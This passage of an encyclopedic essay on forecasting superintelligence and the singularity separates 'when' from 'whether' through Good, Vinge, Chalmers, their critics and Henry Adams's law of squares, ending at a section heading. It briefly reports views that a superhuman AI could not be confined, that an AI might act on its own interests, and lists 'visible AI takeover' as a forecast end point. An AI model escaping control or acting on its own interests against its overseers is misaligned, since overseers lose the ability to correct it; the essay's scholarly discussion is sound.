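# Forecasting self-improving AI, superintelligence and the technological singularity: a question of when, or of whether?

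## What a timeline forecast says, and how "when" differs from "whether"

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will match human intelligence, when they will surpass it, and how fast progress will be after that. People have made such forecasts since the early years of electronic computers. The forecasters have included mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers, and more recently AI companies and specialist forecasting groups. Many of them believe that technology is changing ever faster, so self-improving AI is only a matter of time. Others expect progress to slow well before that point, or doubt that machines will ever reach it.

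People can disagree about when an AI milestone will arrive and about whether it will arrive at all, and the two disagreements are easy to confuse. A *timeline forecast* gives how likely the milestone is to have arrived by each future date. A complete forecast covers both questions, but a single year covers only "when".

### Several milestones, several dates

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), places AGI at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It describes superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that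 finishes perhaps ten times sooner. Such a system could arrive many years after AGI, or never.

In *recursive self-improvement*, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. This can begin before AGI, for example when an AI model selects or writes training data for its successor. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that this is happening now. The process won't necessarily speed up. Each round adds research ability, but the remaining problems may also get harder, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. In an *intelligence explosion*, ability grows faster than difficulty, so each round comes faster than the last and the process ends in superintelligence.

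The *technological singularity* is a point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress. In some models it means, more strictly, the date at which a growth equation reaches infinity. Exponential growth never reaches infinity. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by a steady 2% a year doubles about every 35 years but always stays finite. In *hyperbolic growth*, the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so a rate that starts at 2% is 4% when the quantity reaches 2 and 8% when it reaches 4. The first doubling then takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. The doubling times add up to 50 years, so the equation reaches infinity in year 50.

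No physical quantity reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend a curve heading there into an S shape long before that point. They note that people now use "singularity" loosely for any rapid take-off, whether or not its growth curve heads to infinity.

Forecasters have long dated these events separately. Ray Solomonoff, who according to Genewein and colleagues first discussed hyperbolic growth in connection with AI self-improvement, estimated dates for six milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published forecasts for two events in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is the arrival of the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. All of them thought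 this likely to come in 2027. The second is the arrival of *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Their estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

The word "timelines" covers even more than this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six end points that people may have in mind: a system with particular capabilities, some effect on the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, a point of no return, a visible AI takeover and the death of everyone. Two people whose forecasts are five years apart may agree completely if one is thinking of automated research and the other of changes in the physical economy.

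### Good's argument of 1965

The best-known argument that links these milestones comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few sentences in the original, and it has five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
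3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth needs more support than Good gave it. A machine that designs a better machine starts a sequence of improvements, but that sequence may level off. If each generation brought half the improvement of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain. When Good wrote "unquestionably", he assumed that the improvements would not shrink in this way, and that they would not take longer and longer to complete.

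The argument is also conditional. It concerns what would happen if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, so Good needed separate reasons to think one could be built. He thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had earlier sketched a route. It suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

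In 1962 Good offered 1978 as a guess for when all this would happen, "for what it is worth". He added that he might be wrong, and that machines might have a ceiling which left them enormously useful for finding information but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He called it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. The essay therefore contains a guess about when and a separate judgement, at better than even odds, about whether. In 1965 he gave a longer window and a probability, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He did not calculate this probability, and he introduced his conclusions as primarily his own opinions. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, again mentioned an argument for such a machine "within a few decades".

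The century ended without one, but his technical guesses fairly describe today's leading systems. He expected a very large artificial neural network with many parts working in parallel, fluent in ordinary language and taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement.

The missed date does not affect the five steps of Good's argument, because they never depended on a year. But "more probable than not" by 2000 left under 50% for all other outcomes combined, and Good did not divide that remainder between "later" and "never". Nobody can therefore work out how far the missed date should have lowered his confidence that the machine would be built at all.

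### A probability for every date, and one for never

A forecast that keeps the two questions apart has this form:

P(by date t) = P(ever) × P(by t, given ever)

P(ever) is the chance that the milestone ever arrives. The last term describes how the arrival date is distributed over time if it does. The *probability of never* is 1 − P(ever). As t gets later, the chance of arrival by t rises towards P(ever), and it reaches 100% only if the forecaster has ruled out never.

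Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. Anna is sure that it will arrive eventually, so her 50% is 100% × 50%. Ben thinks there is a 40% chance that it never arrives, which leaves a 60% chance that it does. To reach the same 50%, he must believe that AGI, if it arrives at all, has a five-in-six chance of arriving by the end of 2040. If 2040 ends without AGI, each of them rules out arrival by that date and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add to 100%.

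| | Anna, before | Ben, before | Anna, after | Ben, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2040 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| AGI arrives later | 50% | 10% | 100% | 20% |
| AGI never arrives | 0% | 40% | 0% | 80% |

Anna and Ben made the same public forecast and saw the same thing happen. Anna is still as certain as before that AGI is coming and has only changed the date she expects it, while Ben now thinks it will probably never come.

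When a forecast date passes without the milestone, a forecaster's new probability that it will never happen is the old probability divided by the chance they had given of missing the date. If that chance was 50%, the probability of "never" doubles. Ben goes from 40% to 80%, a forecaster who allowed 1% goes to 2%, and Anna stays at zero. A missed date therefore makes "never" more likely only for forecasters who had given it some probability. The miss doesn't show whether Anna or Ben had the better view, since both had given it the same chance. Someone who had trusted them equally would go from 20% on "never" to 40%.

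The same arithmetic applies to searches for lost objects. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) examines how people handle it. In one of its problems, a tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night. Buses run every half hour, but only 60% of routes still operate so late. If no bus has come by 11:55, the chance that one will come before midnight has dropped from 60% to 20%. But the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has doubled, from 10% to 20%, because fewer possible arrival times remain. Falk and colleagues contrast this with Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl. He stays certain as one bust after another is broken and found empty, and he finds the pearl when he smashes the last one himself.

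Most people find this hard. Of 61 students, only 12 saw that the long-run chance falls while the short-run chance rises, and none got a full set of numbers right. Gwern Branwen, who transcribed the chapter, pointed out in the forum post *Hope Function* that the problem also describes someone who checks every year whether AI has arrived. That person can consistently think AI is more likely to arrive next year than it was last year, but less likely to arrive at all. The analogy is imperfect, because the wait for AI has no fixed end like midnight, and nobody knows whether AI is equally likely to arrive in each year.

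How much doubt should rise after years of failure depends on how early the forecaster expected success. Tom Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, weighs several rival probability distributions for AGI and adjusts the weights for the failure to build it by the end of 2020. One example starts with 20% on "AGI impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of one half to the first year of trying, one third to the next year if the first fails, then one quarter, and so on. Under that rule, 45 failures in a row have a chance of only 1 in 46, so after them the weight on "impossible" rises to 92%. The increase is so large because the rule makes success likely in the first few years. A forecaster who had given those 45 years little chance of success would barely change their estimate. If Ben had put only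 a tenth of his 60% before 2040, reaching that year without success would raise his probability of never from 40% to about 43%.

### How "whether" drops out of sight

Without prompting, some people ignore the possibility that an event will never happen. In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, 14 of the 61 students treated the letter or the bus as certain to turn up in at least one of their answers, although the stated chance was 80% or 60%. Published forecasts omit that possibility in less obvious ways.

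Forecasts often leave a condition unstated, such as "if progress continues". Lifland and colleagues state theirs: nobody deliberately slows AI development down substantially. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and puts the chance of no slowdown at 70%. The overall chance is then 45%, so arrival in 2027 is less likely than not, even though it is likely if nobody slows down. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth in hardware quality, investment and algorithmic efficiency to get roughly a tenfold gain in effective computing power each year, or ten billion times in a decade. They ask readers to assume that these trends last, then discuss what might stop them, including shortages of money, energy and training data. Quoting the ten-billion figure without that assumption leaves out the question of whether the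 growth will continue. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for obstacles that would keep intelligent systems from building more intelligent ones.

Survey questions can also hide the probability that AGI never arrives. Asked for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, Anna and Ben both answer 2040, and Ben's 40% chance of never isn't recorded. A third person, who gives never a 60% chance, can't truthfully name a year. If that person leaves the question blank and the survey excludes blank answers, the published median comes only from people who thought AGI at least as likely as not. Surveys of AI researchers have to deal with this in their wording. Papers can omit the same information. In the abstract of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says he will make a case for believing that superhuman AI will arrive within the first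 third of the 21st century, but gives no probability that it won't.

Loose definitions also make forecasts hard to judge. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in its foothills. No growth curve has reached infinity, so these claims depend on the looser meaning of "singularity", under which people can dispute them indefinitely. Definitions of AGI vary too. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy counts only programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A system could pass the median-person test of Genewein and colleagues but fail Davidson's on price alone. A forecaster who had predicted only "AGI by 2027"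 could then claim success while a critic declared the date missed, and neither would have learned anything about whether the stricter milestone will ever arrive.

The bar for superintelligence can also rise as better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the work. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by allowing their imaginary team of experts only the technology of 2010.

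## Vinge and Chalmers: superintelligence as bound to come unless something prevents it

Good's predicted date was wrong, but his argument didn't depend on it, and two later writers tried to strengthen the argument. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, argued that superhuman intelligence would arrive by one route or another and that nobody could hold it back. David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument as a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Both thought superintelligence was coming unless something prevented it, a claim whose strength depends on what counts as preventing it.

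### Vinge's case

Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and he wrote about it in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the central passage, quoted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. As evidence, he said that science-fiction writers like himself could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. So even in this first version, a big enough catastrophe would stop the process.

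Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium. Computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, and largely on that basis he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He argued that progress would then speed up because the new minds would be doing the work, including creating still more intelligent minds in even less time. He compared this with the rise of humans. Natural selection tests adaptations on living animals, while people can imagine the consequences of an action beforehand and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could simulate consequences at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people had left the other animals.

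The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be postponed indefinitely, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't say how surprised, which makes the forecast hard to score. The event did not come before 2005, and as of December 2026, the end of 2030 is still four years away.

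Vinge was more confident that superhuman intelligence would arrive than he was about how. He thought computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. Large networks might do so together with their users, or the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain. He gave the existence of several possible routes as another reason for confidence that superhuman intelligence would arrive.

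Having several routes helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose that three routes each have a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 66%. Now suppose that all three need hardware to keep improving, which has a 60% chance, and that if it does, each independently has a 50% chance of success. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops to about 53%. Adding more routes with the same weakness could not raise it above 60%. Vinge wrote that all his routes except the biological one depended largely on better hardware.

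Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a country that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else made the advance first.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. Vinge also argued that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, and that nobody could keep it confined. A government that believed him would see little advantage in winning the race. His argument is stronger for the steps leading up to such a machine. Each step is useful to whoever takes it, so competitors might reach the threshold without any of them having decided to cross it.

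### What Vinge thought failure would look like

The word "can" in Vinge's claim allows that the singularity may never happen, and he took that possibility seriously. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had accepted an estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, or if machines could not think, as some philosophers argued, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. He thought people would probably see this period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

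Two years later he told *Wired* magazine that *if* people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to machines smarter than any human, according to an extract in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet. This conditional claim is much weaker than the one in his essay, because it leaves open whether anyone will make machines as smart as humans.

In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) suggested that software could be the obstacle, because the best possible performance of a software system might rise only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same fixed amount of performance. Making the hardware a million times more powerful takes about twenty doublings, so it would add only about twenty times that amount.

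Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described signs that the singularity would not happen. Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly. Nobody can make proper use of better chips, so demand for them falls and manufacturers stop improving them before reaching any physical limit. In 2040, ageing enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is. This was useful because Vinge stated in advance what evidence would count against him. So far the evidence has gone the other way. Developers of neural networks found software that improves with more computing power, and they have bought advanced chips in enormous quantities.

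In both talks Vinge called the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, and in 2005 he added that it was "not at all a sure thing". Someone who gave catastrophe a 40% chance, the singularity 35% and stagnation 25% would agree with the first claim and still think that the singularity probably won't happen.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wanted an argument in which such conditions were explicit. He used three labels. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

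1. Someone will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The conclusion's time frame is the sum of the three periods, which is still roughly "within centuries". Chalmers chose these long periods deliberately. He thought that the main bottleneck was software, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to dates. Separately from the argument, he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades (by 2040), but he gave it a somewhat better than even chance before 2100. That forecast now looks slow next to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of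 November 2026.

**There will be AI.** Chalmers's main support for this premise is brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in enough detail to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain appears to be a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough for the simulation to behave as intelligently as the original. He later gave what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates" of how long this would take. One century should be more than enough to simulate individual cells and their connections, another to capture whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall structure, and a third to add a body and its surroundings.

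Chalmers also argues from evolution. A process with no intelligence or foresight produced human intelligence, so people, who have both, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that evolution may have succeeded by luck, with intelligence arising on only a tiny fraction of suitable planets. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on one of those planets, so evolution's success here is weak evidence of the difficulty. Species that evolved some intelligence separately, such as octopuses, are better evidence, because human observers could have existed without them. Because of this problem, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role from then on.

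**AI will lead to AI+.** Here Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programmers who write an AI directly can improve the program, and those who train one can improve the learning algorithm or train it for longer. Human reproduction also makes intelligent beings, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children.

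Chalmers admits that brain emulation has the same defect. Beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. His best evidence that AI will arrive therefore concerns a method that may stop at the human level, while the evolutionary argument, which he demoted, points to a more extendible method. He suggests that emulations would help with the search for something better. They could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and researchers could modify them or study them to learn how thinking works. That is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument. In practice the problem hasn't arisen, because the most capable systems so far have come from machine learning, which developers have extended many times.

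**AI+ will lead to AI++.** This is Good's step from a better designer to an explosion. Chalmers imagines a sequence of machines, each built by the one before it and more intelligent than its builder by at least some fixed margin. After enough generations, the sequence reaches AI++. This requires gains in intelligence to bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the *proportionality thesis* and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

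The outcome depends heavily on whether the gains hold steady or shrink from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both sequences begin with the same 10% step, so an observer who had seen only one successful round of self-improvement could not tell which sequence had started.

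Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is brief. He says that small differences in ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to give the world the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is one comparison at one point on the scale, and nobody has measured how much more intelligent Turing was. It gives some reason to expect large returns just above the human level, but hardly any to expect them dozens of generations later. But Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

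Chalmers also has a fallback argument, based on speed alone. Suppose designers double the speed of computers every two years, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. Each doubling would take half as long as the one before, as in hyperbolic growth, so speed would pass every finite limit within four years. Even if speed stayed finite, a mind of ordinary quality running extremely fast would have some of the effects of superintelligence. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years.

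### Does "absent defeaters" settle whether?

Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have. He deliberately avoided defining defeaters as anything that would prevent a singularity, which would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. Some obstacles therefore count as defeaters, while others would make a premise of his argument false.

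| Obstacle | What would go wrong | Is it a defeater? | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on intelligence | Humans are already close to the maximum | No | It would be surprising if evolution had just reached the ceiling |
| Failure to take off | Humans can't build anything smarter than themselves | No | The support for the first two premises suggests that they can |
| Diminishing returns | Each improvement is smaller than the last | No | Small gains in ability tend to produce large gains in design |
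| Weak correlation | Machines get better at building machines, but not at anything people care about | No | They could still build other systems that have the missing abilities |
| Disaster or lack of resources | War, an accident or a shortage of energy or money ends the work | Yes | Disasters are possible; energy will probably last for many generations of AI+ |
| Unwillingness or prevention | People or machines decide not to build a successor, or stop others from doing so | Yes | This is the most likely defeater, but it is far from certain |

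Accepting the argument therefore doesn't give a person a probability that superintelligence will ever arrive. Suppose someone thinks each of the three premises has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, and that there is a 60% chance no defeater will ever intervene. The chance of superintelligence is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 31%. Quoting only the conclusion, with or without "absent defeaters", hides both the doubts about the premises and the doubts about whether a defeater will intervene.

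Some defeaters, such as a war that sets technology back by a century, would delay AI without ruling it out. A ban may also only delay it. If a ban had a steady 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 63% chance of collapsing within a century and would almost certainly collapse eventually. Chalmers doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. But human extinction before AI would be permanent, and a ban that grew stronger each year could be too. Making an exception for permanent defeaters leaves open whether superintelligence will come, because it only moves the doubt from the argument's premises to the exception.

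The boundary is also blurred, as Chalmers says in a footnote. A shortage of resources might prevent people from using a capacity they have, or it might mean they never had it. If the energy needed for AI++ were never available, a defender could call the shortage a defeater and keep all three premises, even though superintelligence would never come.

Chalmers and Vinge disagree most about human choice. Vinge thought that competition made restraint useless, while Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely reason for the process to stop. When Chalmers raised the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they sided with Vinge. They thought the American government would not block AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. But Chalmers's point also applies to an AI+, which might not want to build its successor, either because people had designed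 it that way or because it saw that a successor would be against its interests. Competition between countries would not remove that obstacle unless some other AI+ was willing to continue.

### The replies of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two issues to commentaries on Chalmers's article, and Chalmers answered 26 of them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). By his count, about four wholeheartedly expected a singularity, eleven leaned that way or were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Only three of those seven discussed his premises in any detail. These counts are weak evidence of expert opinion in general, because the contributors were people interested in the topic.

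The economist Robin Hanson accepted Chalmers's premises but thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because ordinary growth would lead to the same result. Civilisation is already far more capable than it was 100,000 years ago, and average IQ scores in rich countries have risen by about three points per decade. Chalmers answered that this would be too slow, since people would gain only 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but not to AI++. He also said that Hanson gave no argument for a large speed-up. That seems unfair, because Hanson had pointed out that doubling times fell from about 100,000 years among foragers to 1,000 years among farmers and 15 years in the industrial economy, and had argued that one more change of that size would bring doublings every few months or less. This is an argument for a speed-up, although two or three past transitions are thin evidence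 for another.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements will approach a limit if each is much smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that he had defined his sequence so that every step exceeds some fixed size. This reply is logically correct, but McDermott's objection still applies to the claim that such a sequence will exist, which Chalmers accepts that people can question.

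The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary computers cannot produce AI++, because they cannot create machines that compute more than any ordinary computer can. Chalmers answered that a higher intelligence needn't belong to a higher class of computer. If human minds are ordinary computations, then so are those of mice and apes, and the whole range from a mouse to Einstein lies within one class, which may have plenty of room above Einstein.

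Other contributors thought that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that designers could include whatever proved essential, for example by giving the machine a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. The literary theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could soon simulate something as complex as a brain, or repeat what evolution did. Chalmers relied on his long timescale to answer him. Both replies make the prediction harder to test, because each extra requirement lengthens the task and "within centuries" leaves room for many delays.

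The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humans may live in a simulation whose creators will shut it down before AI++ can threaten them, or that humans may destroy themselves by more ordinary means. Chalmers disputed the point about the simulation, but on self-destruction he simply said that his conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters. Prinz could therefore accept the argument and still think that superintelligence would never arrive.

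Chalmers was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the matter might largely depend on it. But according to Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the symposium, one contributor, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, argued that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design, which directly challenges the thesis.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley tested Good's reasoning by applying it to education. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a "superteacher", trained to be better than any existing teacher, could train still better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Almost nobody expects one. As Chalmers observes, it isn't clear that anyone can train the first superteacher. Nor does it follow that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the brain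 may bring diminishing returns. The two arguments have the same form, so the form alone cannot establish an intelligence explosion. A defender of Good's argument has to show that designing AI differs from teaching in relevant ways. The most plausible difference is that designers can change a machine's hardware and how it learns, while a teacher has to work with the pupil's brain.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumption

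The philosopher David Thorstad took up the neglected premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the claim that self-improving machines will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That would require very rapid growth over a long period, which is unusual, so he thinks supporters of the claim need unusually strong evidence. He finds that Chalmers and Bostrom don't provide it.

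Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Hardware will run into physical limits. The slowest part of a process also limits how fast the whole can go. If AI did nine tenths of a research project instantly and the last tenth still took as long as before, the project would be only ten times faster, however intelligent the AI became.

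He also argues that more computing power has brought disappointing gains in performance. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear growth in playing strength. Vinge had guessed at this pattern in 2005, with each doubling of hardware adding a fixed amount.

The chess example shows how much the choice of scale matters. Chess ratings are already logarithmic, because every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains a steady number of points per year therefore improves its odds exponentially. Chalmers had already acknowledged that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. He asked for a measure that fits people's intuitions about intelligence, but there is no agreed measure for minds far above the human level. This uncertainty also weakens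 Thorstad's evidence, because linear growth on a chosen scale doesn't show whether the machine's effects on the world are growing slowly or fast.

Thorstad's objections are stronger against Good and Vinge, who expected a rapid runaway, than against Chalmers, who allows decades for each step after AI. Slow growth could still reach AI++ eventually, but it might never do so if the gains keep shrinking and progress levels off. Current evidence doesn't show which would happen many generations beyond today's systems.

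### Could machine intelligence be impossible?

Other critics attack the first premise. If they are right, the probability that superintelligence never comes is 100%, and forecasting a date is pointless. Vinge cited two of them, John Searle and Roger Penrose, when he discussed why the singularity might not happen.

Searle, a philosopher, imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, this person gives good written answers to questions in Chinese but understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Ned Block made a related point with an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks up the right one. Chalmers rejects their conclusions, but his forecast doesn't depend on refuting them, because he defines intelligence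 by behaviour alone. A system that produces superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

Penrose, a mathematical physicist, does challenge what machines can do. Like the philosopher J. R. Lucas before him, he relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose and Lucas hold that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their minds cannot be following rules of this kind. A common reply is that mathematicians can be sure of the statement only if they know the rules are consistent, and people don't know this about rules as complicated as those that might describe a human mind.

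Chalmers's shorter answer is that engineers could try to build a machine that uses the quantum processes Penrose thinks the brain relies on. Penrose holds that no ordinary computer can reproduce these processes, but he accepts that they are physical. The same answer works for Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that brains follow explicit symbolic rules but allowed that they might work more like networks of simple connected units. Modern neural networks are systems of that sort, so Dreyfus's objection has little force against them. If Penrose is right, AI could still take a very long time, because engineers would have to build a machine on physical processes that nobody yet understands. To show that AI is impossible, critics need a stronger claim, such as that a non-physical mind acts on the brain and that nobody could copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't consider the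 question entirely settled.

A newer objection is that machine intelligence is possible in principle but people cannot reach it by training. Iris van Rooij and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), imagine an engineer with ideal learning methods and examples of how people behave in different situations. The engineer has to find a program of limited size whose behaviour matches human behaviour noticeably better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about computation, that no practical method can do this in general. As the situations become more complex, the resources required soon exceed anything available.

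The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. It covers arbitrary patterns of behaviour, but human behaviour may have a structure that makes it much easier to learn, especially for systems whose design suits that structure. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, for example, is intractable in general, yet programs routinely solve cases with thousands of cities. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance. That doesn't contradict a theorem about ever larger problems, but it suggests that human behaviour isn't among the hardest cases. To show that training cannot lead to AGI, someone would have to prove that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn, and nobody has done so.

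Better measurements would narrow some of these disagreements, above all the one about diminishing returns, but would not settle all of them. Fisher and Severini (2025), who sort the camps in the singularity debate into strong and weak ones, trace the dispute to non-technical questions. For example, Searle and Chalmers could watch the same machine pass every test and still disagree about whether it was intelligent. Thorstad and Chalmers could also disagree about who has to prove that a given growth curve will continue.

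## Von Foerster's 1960 equation and its singularity in November 2026

Good's and Chalmers's arguments both depend on whether each improvement is large enough to speed up the next, and neither man had measurements that could settle this. Other writers have looked for the answer in history by fitting an equation to past growth and working out when the equation reaches a limit or infinity. The most famous date from this method is Friday 13 November 2026, which has just passed.

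### Henry Adams's law of squares

The American historian Henry Adams made an early attempt. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he proposed a "law of acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal output was doubling, and extended it to human thought in 1909. His brother Brooks published the 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* after Henry's death.

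Adams divided history into phases according to the forces that people understood and used. He borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity and supposed that thought in each phase moves at the square of its speed in the phase before, so each phase lasts the square root of the previous one's length in years. He dated the Mechanical Phase to the 300 years from 1600 to 1900. The Electric Phase would last the square root of 300, or about 17 and a half years by his rounding, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

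Adams also considered a Mechanical Phase that lasted until 2000, making it 400 years long. The next two phases would then take 20 years and about four and a half years, and the limit would come in about 2025. He called the difference negligible, although moving one boundary by 100 years had moved the end by 104.

A worse problem with the calculation is that its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years, so the Electric Phase would end in 1905. Calculated in decades, it would end in about 1955. Nothing in history makes the year the right unit, so Adams's dates have no real basis.

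He made only modest claims for them. He left physicists to find the proper formula, and he was unsure what would happen at the limit. Thought might settle into a very long stationary period, or people might gain control of forces on a cosmic scale.

### The equation of 1960

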